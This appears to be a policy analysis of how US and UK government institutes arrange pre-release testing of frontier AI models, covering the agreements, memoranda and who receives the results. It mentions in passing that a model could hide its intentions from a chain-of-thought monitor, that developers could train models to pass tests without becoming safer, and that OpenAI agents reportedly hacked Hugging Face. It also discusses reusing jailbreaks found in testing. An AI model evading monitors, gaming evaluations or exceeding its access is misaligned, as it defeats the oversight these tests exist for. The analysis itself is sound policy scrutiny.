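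NIST hasn't said that it signed any of the five developers' agreements under clause 4.6, and it didn't need the clause to make them, because a federal laboratory can reach a separate agreement with a company whether or not an earlier contract mentions the possibility. The dates are consistent with the memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, eight months after the template, being the kind of separate agreement the clause describes. The agreements of May 2026 could be too, since the classified testing described in Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) is the kind of work that clause 4.6 had set aside.

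NIST could also have kept the CRADA form for secret work, since the two-party template has a box for projects that involve classified or otherwise restricted subjects. The institute has signed CRADAs of its own, too. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), dated 27 March, announced one with a nonprofit that makes software for analyzing data without handing it over. The project concerns how to evaluate an AI system when the model, the data or the test questions have to stay confidential, including for national security reasons. If that works, testers could get results without ever holding a copy of the model or documents a developer supplies, and the developer could rely less on promises about them.

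So CAISI knew how to use a CRADA for AI evaluation at about the time it was renegotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI, yet a spokesperson called the updated documents MOUs. The reason may simply have been speed. An MOU also lets both sides leave awkward questions about results and liability unsettled. No public information shows which reason mattered.

### Whether a newer template has replaced it

The December 2023 text is no longer current. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, shifted its focus toward innovation and adoption, and said that existing members "must sign an amendment". In the Federal Register the same day, NIST said only that members "may be asked" to sign. By the end of July, NIST had sent draft amendments to all original members whose contracts were still active.

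NIST does not appear to have published the amended contract. In October, its page for new applicants stated that a template "will be made available to qualifying applicants", so an organization now has to apply and qualify before it can read the terms. NIST was more open in 2023, when its FAQ directed readers with questions about intellectual property to the contract itself.

One amended term is public because NIST explained it to members. Members may describe their role only in a set statement of a couple of sentences, and NIST warns that it will "take appropriate action" against anyone who goes further. A member who wants to publish an opinion article about the work must first send NIST the draft. These rules restrict what members say about the consortium but don't limit what the government does. It is unclear how the rules fit with the freedom to disclose results in clause 4.4. The set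 statement also includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium", which is consistent with the old division between shared research on methods and separate tests of particular models.

That division may have become less sharp. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the Federal Register notice that looks automated, describes possible "separate research groups" for national security work. NIST would choose which members could join them and would set extra security requirements later. If the summary is accurate, some of this work could now take place within the consortium. But national security research doesn't necessarily involve testing a specific model, so clause 4.6 could have stayed unchanged even with the new groups.

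Original members who sign the amendment probably keep any clauses it doesn't change. New members might receive a rewritten contract. For either group, the clauses on contributions, results and damages may differ from the 2023 versions.

### From the template to the secret agreements

NIST's published contracts are good evidence of how its lawyers tend to write. Four contracts for quite different projects limit what the agency can do with a company's material but do not expressly limit the purposes for which it can use the results. If NIST staff started the developers' agreements from a standard template, the first draft probably did the same, and a developer that wanted a limit on the use of jailbreaks would have had to ask for it.

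It is unclear whether any developer asked for changes to the contract, or what changes it got. NIST offered the consortium contract to hundreds of organizations, few of which had anything it couldn't get elsewhere. In the cybersecurity center's version, NIST says that it intends to sign identical agreements with every member and that it may expel a member that refuses an amendment. A frontier developer is in a much stronger position. NIST has no other source for an unreleased Anthropic model, and Anthropic can decline to supply it. That would have let a developer strike out terms that a university had to accept. But a company that wants the government's goodwill may not push hard, particularly when its engineers want the test results quickly.

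The developers' agreements appear to differ from the templates in at least one respect. In the two-party contract, NIST allows only its own employees on its project team, but in May 2026 it announced that evaluators from other agencies could take part in testing through the TRAINS Taskforce. Either the agreements have a broader rule about who counts as a tester, or another document covers the outside evaluators. If the drafters changed who may do the testing, they may also have loosened or tightened the limits on what testers may do with the results.

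## What the UK has published and what it has not

The British government has been more open than the American one about its dealings with frontier developers. It has published its general memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in full on its website, but these mostly concern public services, science and investment. The terms on which UK AISI tests models are almost certainly in other documents, none of which the government has published.

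### The three memoranda

Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the technology secretary Peter Kyle signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025. In its only sentence on UK AISI, the department and Anthropic say they "will continue their research collaboration" through the company's partnership with the institute, to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to mitigate those risks. The rest covers topics including online government services, support for startups, and the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use its models. Anthropic does not promise in the memorandum to give UK AISI a model before or after release.

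Five months later, the department went further on information sharing with OpenAI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says the two sides may develop a "technical information sharing programme" and work to "deepen knowledge across government" about what models can do and what risks they bring. NIST used similar words about its own agreements in 2026. The wording in both countries suggests that officials outside the testing institute will learn something from the work, but it is too vague to show how much. It would cover anything from a half-hour briefing on how quickly the models are improving to the full report of a jailbreak.

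The OpenAI memorandum also lists "defence and security", alongside justice and education, as an area for possible joint projects, but in a separate section on using AI in government and business. This is weak evidence that test results go to the Ministry of Defence. However, DSIT could be discussing defense projects with OpenAI while its own institute tests OpenAI's models, and the memorandum has no provision for keeping the two activities separate.

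Only Google DeepMind agreed in its memorandum to supply models for UK AISI's work. According to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December, the company will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum doesn't define "priority", which could mean access before other outside testers, higher usage limits, or faster replies to emails. It also doesn't specify whether the access includes models with their safeguards removed. Other developers may also offer priority access, since UK AISI tells job applicants that it has "priority access to top models".

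| Term | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing access | No specific promise. Research with UK AISI continues. | No specific promise. The partnership with UK AISI may expand. | "Priority technical access" to frontier models. |
| Information exchange | Joint research on capabilities and security risks, and use of the Economic Index. | A possible information sharing program, and deeper knowledge "across government". | "Enhanced technical information exchange" on capabilities, economic effects and security risks. |
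| Data handling | No rule. | No rule. | Comply with privacy law. Process no personal data without a separate agreement. |
| Duration | Not stated. | Not stated. | 36 months from the last signature. |
| Legal status | Voluntary and not legally binding, "without prejudice to any binding agreements". | The same. | The same, but with "existing or future" binding agreements. |
| Limits on the use of test results | None. | None. | None. |

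Google DeepMind's memorandum is the only one with a rule on handling data, but it does little to restrict how test results are used. The rule requires compliance with privacy law, including the UK GDPR, the main British data protection law. Under the UK GDPR, an organization that collects personal data, such as an engineer's email address, for one purpose generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one. But capability scores aren't personal data, and jailbreaks normally aren't either.

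The nearest thing to a limit on use is a passage about government purchasing, under which taking part in the memorandum "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind in competitive processes. If UK AISI found that Gemini refused dangerous requests less reliably than a rival's model, and officials cited the finding when they chose a chatbot for schools, Google could complain that it had lost the contract because it cooperated. Officials would have a fair case, based on the wording, that the passage covers participation in the memorandum and not test results.

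Under the same memorandum, DSIT and the company will explore ways to "identify and remediate threats at scale", which hints at how they will handle software flaws. *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the government would look at using two Google agents, Big Sleep, which hunts for unknown flaws in software, and CodeMender, which repairs them. "Remediate" means that the parties intend to fix at least some of what they find, but it doesn't rule out keeping a flaw for some other purpose before fixing it.

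The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic on 1 April 2026 is much like the UK's memorandum with the same company. It provides for "technical exchanges" with safety and security institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute. It contains nothing on model access for testing, data handling, duration or the use of results, and it "is not intended to have legal effect". It gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in regulatory decisions, procurement or grants, but it doesn't prevent a regulator from using what the government learns against the company. The parties may make "separate arrangements" for particular areas, provided these are consistent with the memorandum. They may not have agreed any testing terms, because the Australian Government was still establishing its institute in May 2026, when it announced an agreement to share expertise with the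 UK.

### Evidence of separate testing terms

UK AISI was testing models long before any of the memoranda. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had worked with UK AISI to test its most capable models since November 2023, two years before the company's memorandum. The OpenAI memorandum refers to an "existing partnership" with the institute.

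The phrase "without prejudice to any binding agreements" is weaker evidence that such agreements exist. It means that signing the memorandum does not change any binding agreement between the parties. A lawyer might include it as a precaution without knowing of any such agreement, and Google DeepMind's version refers to "existing or future" agreements, which would make sense even if none existed yet.

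The companies' own descriptions are more direct, but they don't show whether the terms are binding. Anthropic referred to its "respective agreements" with the US and UK institutes, and OpenAI to its "voluntary agreements" with them. "Voluntary" could mean only that OpenAI chose to sign, in which case the terms could still be binding.

The terms may also be scattered over several documents. Anthropic wrote that its work with the institutes "began as initial consultations" and grew into an ongoing partnership with access at various stages of a model's development. OpenAI built custom configurations for particular tests, partly in response to what UK AISI had found. When arrangements grow like this, people often settle terms as they go, by email or in the paperwork for each test. A company that handed over a model without safeguards very likely asked for at least a signed confidentiality agreement,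 but neither side has published one.

Neither company's post mentions any limit on what UK AISI may do with its findings, or any deadline for deleting them. The posts are about how well the collaboration went, so the omission isn't strong evidence that no such terms exist. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names the institute as one of several outside evaluators but gives no terms.

### How UK AISI describes its practice

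UK AISI has been fairly open about how it protects confidential information. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote before it was renamed in February 2025, explains that the institute divides its staff into groups with different levels of access. Each group has a list of named members, who see material only if they need it for their work. Staff use code names for each main company and each pre-release test, so that people outside the testing team can't easily tell which model is under discussion. The institute follows the government's usual procedures for commercially sensitive information, adds measures of its own, and regularly has its systems probed for weaknesses.

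Like the access logs in the White House framework, these precautions would help an investigator find out who had seen the material, but they don't limit what those people do with it. UK AISI also describes the procedures in the post without promising any developer that it will keep them.

UK AISI wrote that testers need to protect the integrity of their tests, for example through "non-logging guarantees", under which a company agrees not to record what the testers do with its model. A developer with those records could train its next model to do well on the institute's questions without making the model any safer. If the developer never has the questions, nobody has to police how it uses them. The institute plainly saw that the other side in a test might misuse the material. It is not public whether the developers asked for similar protection against the government, or got it.

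In the same post, UK AISI lists what it considers necessary for a good test: a helpful-only model, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the results of the developer's own tests, and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular task. Fine-tuning makes it harder to separate what a company supplies from what the testers produce, and NIST's research contract relies on that distinction. If British testers train a company's model to be better at biology, the model still belongs to the company in one sense, but the testers produced its new ability. UK AISI acknowledged that its work might create systems more dangerous than the ones it received and wrote that they would need protection "accordingly", but it didn't mention who would own them or decide how they could be used.

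A developer may not hear everything the testers learn. When UK AISI wrote the post, it was still "developing our understanding" of how to tell a developer about findings that might bear on national security. It evidently passes on a good deal, including the dozen or more vulnerability reports that OpenAI received in 2025. But the most dangerous findings are likely to be among the hardest for it to share. If the institute withheld a jailbreak from the developer on security grounds, the developer wouldn't know to fix it, and anyone in government who had the description could keep using it.

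UK AISI's stated purposes are broad. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) sets out plans for "clear information-sharing channels" with policymakers, foreign partners, companies, academics and the public. The paper calls UK AISI a "secondary check" rather than a regulator, but adds that its work informs policymaking and provides technical tools for regulation. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, also by UK AISI, goes a bit further, describing evaluations as "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". A government that intervened on this basis might well act against the company that supplied the model.

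So the unpublished terms probably don't limit UK AISI to helping developers fix their products. If they did, the institute would have been openly breaking them from the start. The terms could still include narrower restrictions. For example, the government could promise not to attack a live product, or not to use a volunteered result in an enforcement case, and still learn how dangerous the models are becoming.

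The 2024 document says that UK AISI gives its feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy" and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. This sentence may come from the testing terms, since it reads like a contract and the web page is meant to introduce the institute to the public. Under such a clause, a company that delayed a launch because of a mistaken finding would have trouble blaming the testers. The document also says that the institute keeps its methods confidential and publishes only "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It doesn't say whether the company has any influence over the selection.

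### The research memorandum with Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has another memorandum with UK AISI, for joint research. They announced it in December 2025 together with the general memorandum, but neither appears to have published its text. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* promises "shared access to data and ideas" and joint publications. Google DeepMind's announcement, by Isaac and Larter, also includes access to the company's "proprietary models".

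Both announcements list research on how AI affects the economy and on how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Isaac and Larter add the social and emotional effects of AI systems on their users. Most of this is ordinary academic work that the researchers mean to publish, so restricting the use of the results would make little sense.

Kahn asked whether the institute could stay objective when it tests the models of a company that is also its research partner. Isaac didn't answer directly, but he described the research agreement as "a separate kind of relationship from other points of interaction" and told Kahn that it dealt with future questions rather than present models. Neither party pays the other under the agreement. His reply is good evidence that the research memorandum does not contain the testing terms.

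The two kinds of work could still overlap. Researchers studying how to monitor a model's reasoning may discover a way for the model to hide its intentions from the monitor. In a current version of Gemini, that would be the sort of weakness a safeguard test is meant to find. The research terms apparently favor publication, while the testing terms presumably favor secrecy. Outsiders have neither text, so they can't tell which terms would apply.

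UK AISI also has a partnership with Microsoft. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* covers methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and the effectiveness of safeguards, but does not include the partnership's terms. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the British work in nearly the same words.

### Questions to the government

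Google DeepMind let UK AISI test Gemini 3 before release. In January 2026, a Member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given equivalent access to their latest models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" because of "commercial and security sensitivities", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions.

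NIST gave a similar reason for keeping its memoranda secret in 2024. The reason only partly fits the question, which was about access to each company's most recent models before their public release. Those models were already public, so much of the commercial information was no longer secret, and the sensitive part may have been which companies had refused access. The reason would be a reasonable answer to a question about forthcoming products, because a list of models under test would reveal what companies were about to launch.

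The government was less strict about this later in the year. In September a Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In October Narayan himself announced that the institute was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Both statements came amid reports of lost access, covered in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), when the government had reason to show that its testers were still getting models. Ministers can evidently name a model under test when it suits them, but they have been less open about the terms.

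In March 2026, an MP asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with the three companies under their memoranda. Narayan answered that the "full details of these agreements" were on GOV.UK, according to Parallel Parliament. The memoranda are published there in full, but they contain no measurable deliverables. He then turned to UK AISI's testing and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed dozens of vulnerabilities before releasing their models. A quick reader could think that the published memoranda governed that testing.

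Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has also asked about voluntary arrangements. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. She didn't ask what the arrangements contain or ask to see the testing agreements.

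Onwurah addressed the letter to Narayan at the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. This suggests that the government had moved responsibility for AI out of DSIT, the department that agreed the memoranda. The move may have little effect on the memoranda, which aren't binding. It could affect the testing terms more if they name DSIT, because any limit on sharing material outside the department would then depend on which officials now count as part of it.

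No freedom of information request appears to have produced the testing terms either. One request about the OpenAI memorandum, described by IT Brief UK, asked about public benefits and how many projects had got past the experimental stage. Another asked for full copies of all legal agreements with Anthropic and several other organizations. But it went to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which doesn't run UK AISI and had no obvious reason to hold its agreements.

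## Who receives the results

Any limits on an institute passing its test results to another agency, government or company would be in the unpublished testing terms. Presidents' public instructions to federal agencies about sharing, and agreements between governments, show who could receive results but rarely who has received them. In the clearest documented case of one government body passing a particular model's results to another, UK AISI shared its findings on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart in June 2024.

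### The developer

Testers usually share some results with the developer, as the vulnerability reports of 2025 show. They seem largely free to decide how much to share, unless the agreement gives the developer a right to more.

For a time, the US institute was under presidential instructions to share its results with developers. In National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, President Biden told the institute to test at least two frontier models before their release. Before deployment, it was to give the developers feedback on the risks it found and on ways to reduce them. If any agency decided that a model could be used to do significant harm to public safety, the institute was to be the main channel for telling the developer, even if the finding came from a nuclear weapons laboratory.

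President Trump has since revoked that memorandum. The nearest current equivalent is in Executive Order 14409, which led to the secret White House framework. As printed in the Federal Register, the order directs officials to set up a classified process to assess models' hacking abilities, and to share the assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Officials could therefore tell a company that its model had crossed the threshold without explaining how they knew.

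The same wording doesn't limit a developer to assessments of its own models, and it doesn't require the developer's consent before outside researchers see assessments of those models. The framework may add both protections. Without them, a company's rivals could receive its assessments. Suppose testers find that a jailbreak for one company's model also works on a competitor's. They would have a good reason to warn the competitor, but the first company might object that describing the jailbreak reveals how its filters work. It is unclear who would decide, or whether the first company would even know that a warning was being considered.

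### Other US agencies

On 20 November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other initial members:

- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is also an intelligence agency
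- the Department of Energy, with ten national laboratories that it oversees
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. NIST didn't name the newcomers, so outsiders can't tell whether they include another intelligence agency or a regulator that oversees the developers.

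The members agreed to pool their expertise and equipment, develop new tests, assess national security risks together and run joint exercises in which they attack models to find weaknesses. Their subjects range from nuclear and biological security to "conventional military capabilities". At least some members expected to do the testing themselves. Jessica Baweja, a researcher at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories, described the taskforce as an opportunity for experts to evaluate models before deployment (PNNL, 2024). She didn't mention a test that had taken place.

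Evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, as NIST announced in May 2026, so those agencies' staff can learn the results without CAISI sending them a report. If CAISI runs a test alone and then emails its report to the NSA, a clause requiring the developer's consent, or at least notice to the developer, could apply. But if an NSA analyst helps run the test, she sees the jailbreak work before anyone has written a report. A clause on onward sharing might not apply, because nobody has passed anything to her agency, but she still returns there knowing how to perform the jailbreak.

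To keep participants from taking what they learn in a test back to their agencies, the agreement would have to limit who can take part or make participants promise not to share it there. A rule that mentioned only federal employees would not cover the Pacific Northwest laboratory's researchers, for example, because they work for Battelle, the nonprofit contractor that runs the laboratory.

There is still a good case for letting these specialists take part in the testing. CAISI is small, and its own staff may not know enough about nuclear weapons or foreign hacking groups to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. If CAISI had to exclude the specialists, it would either produce worse results or send them the transcripts afterward, which would spread the material anyway.

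CAISI convenes the taskforce, so it presumably decides whom to invite, although the public documents don't describe a procedure. NIST mentions no requirement to ask the developer or tell it which agencies are taking part. NIST also writes that evaluators "regularly provide feedback" through the taskforce, but doesn't specify who receives it. The recipient could be CAISI, which would use the feedback to improve the tests, or the other members, in which case agencies that had no part in a test might hear how it went.

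### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

National Security Memorandum 25 also set rules for sharing results between agencies, and these were stricter for other agencies than for the institute. Every agency that conducted or paid for safety tests of AI systems had to send the institute its results within 30 days, subject to the usual protections for classified and controlled information. The institute was to give feedback on its own pre-release tests to the president's national security adviser and to other agencies "as appropriate". The White House set no deadline for informing the other agencies and did not name them, so the institute had some freedom to decide which ones needed to know.

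The institute also had to send the president a report at least once a year, through the national security adviser, with copies to other agencies where appropriate. Each report had to summarize the findings of every assessment the institute had made or received, and explain whether any problems had needed fixing and whether the fixes had worked. The first report was due in July 2025, six months after Biden left office. If the institute wrote one, the government doesn't appear to have published it.

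The Department of Energy led the tests for nuclear risks and reported the results separately, in a yearly assessment to the president. The assessment had to include advice on any action needed to prevent unauthorized disclosure of "restricted data", the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. The drafters evidently thought a commercial model might be able to produce such secrets. If one did, the department might be unable to show the developer the model's output.

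Under the memorandum, a company could refuse a test. If it accepted, the memorandum gave it no say over which agencies received the results, though its own agreement with the institute could have set stricter limits on sharing. The memorandum also left other agencies, rather than the institute, to evaluate models they might want to use for national security purposes, but it didn't forbid them to consult the institute's results.

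None of these provisions is still in force. President Trump rescinded and replaced the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The public text of the new memorandum has no rule on sharing the results of tests on developers' models. It doesn't mention the Commerce Department or CAISI, and the commerce secretary isn't among its addressees. A Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times noted that the memorandum's section on AI threats names security officials but not CAISI.

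There may be a rule in the classified annex that the White House was to issue within 90 days, by early September. Agencies can also talk to each other without a presidential memorandum. The Wall Street Journal reported after the change that CAISI was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies. It is less clear what happened to the TRAINS taskforce. NIST had presented it as a way to carry out the 2024 memorandum's approach, and last updated its page on the taskforce a month before Trump rescinded that memorandum.

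While Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were negotiating the agreements that CAISI announced on 5 May 2026, they could read in a public document that feedback on tests might go to the national security adviser and other agencies. A month after the announcement, that document no longer applied. The companies may have no replacement for it unless they wrote their own rule on who receives the results into the agreements.

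The new memorandum also gives agencies a way to get results without going through CAISI. It directs the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies to help protect advanced AI technology. These partnerships may include joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and an agency that takes part will learn of any weakness immediately. The agencies have to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", so CAISI might not hear about the weakness. Under the 2024 memorandum, CAISI would have been entitled to the results of any safety test within a month.

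Under another provision, the intelligence, defense and energy agencies were to start joint "AI data and model exchanges" by early October for shared missions. The White House does not specify whether test results count as data for this purpose. If they do, one agency's copy could become available to several others without a separate decision about each recipient.

### The White House

The Associated Press published a story on 8 November 2026 about officials at the US institute, by then called CAISSI, reporting informally to a White House office. The version in the Argentine newspaper La Nación relied on two unnamed former officials and didn't name the office. The headline described staff as "reporting to the White House", which went slightly further than the text, in which they had been asked to report but had not necessarily started.

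In an earlier, more detailed account, CNA relayed a report by The Information on 12 October that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had, about six months before, invited the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to co-manage the institute. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had led to the plan for three of the institute's senior officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. This may be the arrangement the Associated Press described, or a more formal successor to it.

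If the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources are right, White House officials had been giving the institute orders for some time. The sources said the White House had CAISI take down its May announcement of the new testing agreements. In April, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign only a few days after he started leading CAISI. Some officials connected the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

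Neither the Associated Press nor CNA reported that test results went to the White House under the new arrangement. The arrangement would make such a transfer easier, though, because an official who answers to Cairncross would find it hard to refuse him a transcript. Cairncross and Kratsios also have a reason to see at least some results. Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA's director to consult both of them before deciding whether a model is a covered frontier model, and they can hardly give useful advice without knowing roughly how the model did.

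The president's staff were also entitled to some results under the 2024 memorandum. That memorandum was public and set out what the national security adviser should receive, while an informal reporting line may leave no written rule about what gets reported or who else in the White House sees it. If a developer's agreement lets CAISI share results with "the US government", that plainly includes the White House. If it mentions only the Commerce Department, the developer and the government could reasonably disagree about whether an official who works for both the department and the White House may brief his boss there.

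Some critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that the White House would alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. A developer on bad terms with the administration might instead fear that officials would take too much interest in its weaknesses. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the administration asked the developers for consent or told them about the change. The White House didn't respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

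Trump has also put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The Spanish version of the Associated Press story on América TeVé quotes Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, who thinks the appointment is part of a shift toward treating model safety as a national security matter to be handled in secret. Toh may be right, but his view isn't evidence that Clayton receives the institute's results.

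### Other parts of the British government

UK AISI is part of the government, so ministers and their advisers can presumably ask what it has found. Its documented link with the Home Office is the criminal misuse team that the government announced in February 2025. This partnership doesn't show that the Home Office gets results from pre-release tests. Home Office officials working with the team would want to know whether a new model makes fraud easier, but they could learn a lot from models already on sale.

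The same distinction applies to two British security bodies: the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Either could help UK AISI write difficult hacking or chemistry questions without learning how a particular model answered them. If either body's staff helped run the test, they would see the model's answers, much as an American evaluator would through TRAINS. Evidence that UK AISI works with a security body therefore does not establish whether that body receives results.

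UK AISI's named access lists could settle who receives the results of any given test, because an official who isn't on the list shouldn't see the material. The institute would have to decide whether to include people from other departments. The developer might have a right to object or to see the names, depending on the unpublished testing terms.

### Other governments

The US and British governments signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024 to set up a partnership between their institutes. *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) is the UK government's official summary of the memorandum's main points. The institutes planned to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and share information with each other.

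A broader technology deal followed on 18 September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK lists the partnership between the two institutes among many items, including nuclear energy and quantum computing. On 25 May 2026, the UK signed a memorandum with Australia, described in the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

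| Agreement | Sharing information | Exchanging staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK and US, April 2024 | Share information "across the breadth of their activities", in line with national laws, regulations and contracts. | The institutes will explore it. |
| UK and US, September 2025 | Improve understanding of the most advanced models. Nothing specific on test results. | The institutes will exchange "talent". |
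| UK and Australia, May 2026 | Share information on frontier AI capabilities, and share research findings. | The memorandum "will also open the door" to it. |

For a developer, the most important word in any of these is "contracts", in the 2024 summary. If UK AISI has promised a company to keep its results inside the institute, the memorandum with the US institute doesn't release it from that promise. This protects only companies that obtained such a promise. The UK government doesn't mention any general duty to ask developers for consent or to tell them afterward, so without a contract term, the two institutes appear to decide between themselves whether to share results.

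UK AISI shared its Claude 3.5 Sonnet results under the 2024 memorandum, according to Anthropic's launch post, which FedScoop cited. Anthropic therefore knew about the transfer by the time of the post and was willing to publicize it, but this doesn't establish that the company had a right to refuse or was asked beforehand. It is also unclear what UK AISI handed over. The "results" could have been a page of scores or a full set of transcripts, which would be far more sensitive.

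The US institute had no testing memorandum with Anthropic until August. Any limit on what American officials could do with the results in June, or on which agencies they could give them to, must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the memorandum between the governments or from conditions that UK AISI attached. A developer that gives its model to one institute can therefore have its results passed to another government with which it has signed no testing agreement. Anthropic evidently didn't mind in 2024, when both bodies were safety institutes with similar aims. A company might be more careful now that the American one also assesses the state of international competition.

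When both institutes test a model together, as they did with OpenAI's o1, neither has to send the other much, because each sees the results as they come in. The developer knows that two governments are involved because it gives both access. The developer would have more trouble tracking who learns the results through staff exchanges. A British tester on loan to the American institute could learn the results of tests that UK AISI had no part in and still know them after returning. All three agreements allow for staff exchanges, but the published descriptions include no rules on what returning staff may tell their colleagues.

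The 2025 deal probably changed little about how results are shared. It isn't legally binding, and it takes effect only alongside substantive progress on a separate trade deal. The White House text also leaves the two countries' existing agreements unaffected, so the 2024 memorandum, which has wider wording on information, could continue to operate. The British side would have less to share if UK AISI lost its early access to American models, and that access came into doubt in autumn 2026.

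The agreement with Australia is harder to judge because neither government's account of it includes the full text. "Information on frontier AI capabilities" could mean a confidential score for an unreleased model or, just as easily, a general finding that models are getting better at hacking, which UK AISI publishes anyway. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes the two countries sharing "information and expertise" on emerging capabilities and risks, and best practices for testing, which sounds more like general findings. Australia's institute was still being set up at the time, so it may not have been ready to receive anything more sensitive.

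Neither account mentions developers' contracts, although the full text may. The summary of the UK-US memorandum does mention them. The published documents also don't explain whether an institute may pass on results it received from a partner. For example, if the US institute gave UK AISI its findings on an American model, it is unclear whether UK AISI could share them with Australia, and whether it would have to ask the Americans, the developer or both.

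## What recipients may do with the results

Neither government has published anything about its AI testing that would clearly bar an agency from using a test result for another purpose, even breaking into a foreign computer network. That doesn't mean agencies are doing so. Some other uses would be harmless or even useful, depending largely on the result and what the agency wants to do with it.

### An invented test

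The following example is invented. A developer called Alder gives the US institute a model that it plans to release in six weeks. It supplies one version with the safeguards on and another with them removed. The testers, who include people from other agencies, come away with four things:

- a score, which shows that the model is better at hacking than its rivals
- a transcript, in which the version without safeguards gives expert help with a military engineering problem
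- a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards on the version Alder is about to sell
- an unknown flaw in common office software, which the model found during an exercise

Four groups of officials then ask for the results or for permission to use them. Trade officials want the score so they can compare American companies with foreign ones. A defense laboratory wants the transcript to help improve a weapon. An intelligence agency wants to use the jailbreak to make Alder's commercial product do work it would normally refuse. A military hacking unit wants to use the flaw to get into a foreign government's network.

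The table compares these requests with the public wording. The second column applies if NIST's consortium template governs the test, although its drafters left national security testing of specific models to separate agreements. The third applies if UK AISI ran the same test and the UK's general memoranda are the only terms. "Not forbidden" means that the public wording does not rule out the use.

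| Request | US public statements | Consortium template | UK memoranda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare companies by score | Allowed. Understanding international competition is a stated purpose. | Not forbidden. | Not forbidden. |
| Improve a weapon with the transcript | Not a stated purpose, but not forbidden. | Not forbidden, though passages that repeat Alder's own secrets can go only to member agencies. | Not forbidden, unless the transcript contains personal data. |
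| Use the jailbreak on the live product | Not a stated purpose, but not forbidden. | Not forbidden, if the agency doesn't use the copy that Alder supplied. | Not forbidden. |
| Use the flaw to enter a network | Not a stated purpose, but not forbidden. | Not forbidden, but officials may not use Alder's model to look for such flaws. | Not forbidden. Google DeepMind's memorandum mentions remediating threats. |

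The score is the easiest case because the trade officials want it for a purpose NIST has publicly given for the agreements. Federal ethics rules forbid government employees to use nonpublic information for private gain, so a tester couldn't buy Alder's shares the week before the launch. This matters more now that Anthropic is a listed company. It joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a post on a partisan site. But the ethics rule covers only an employee's personal gain, so it doesn't restrict what the agency does with the score.

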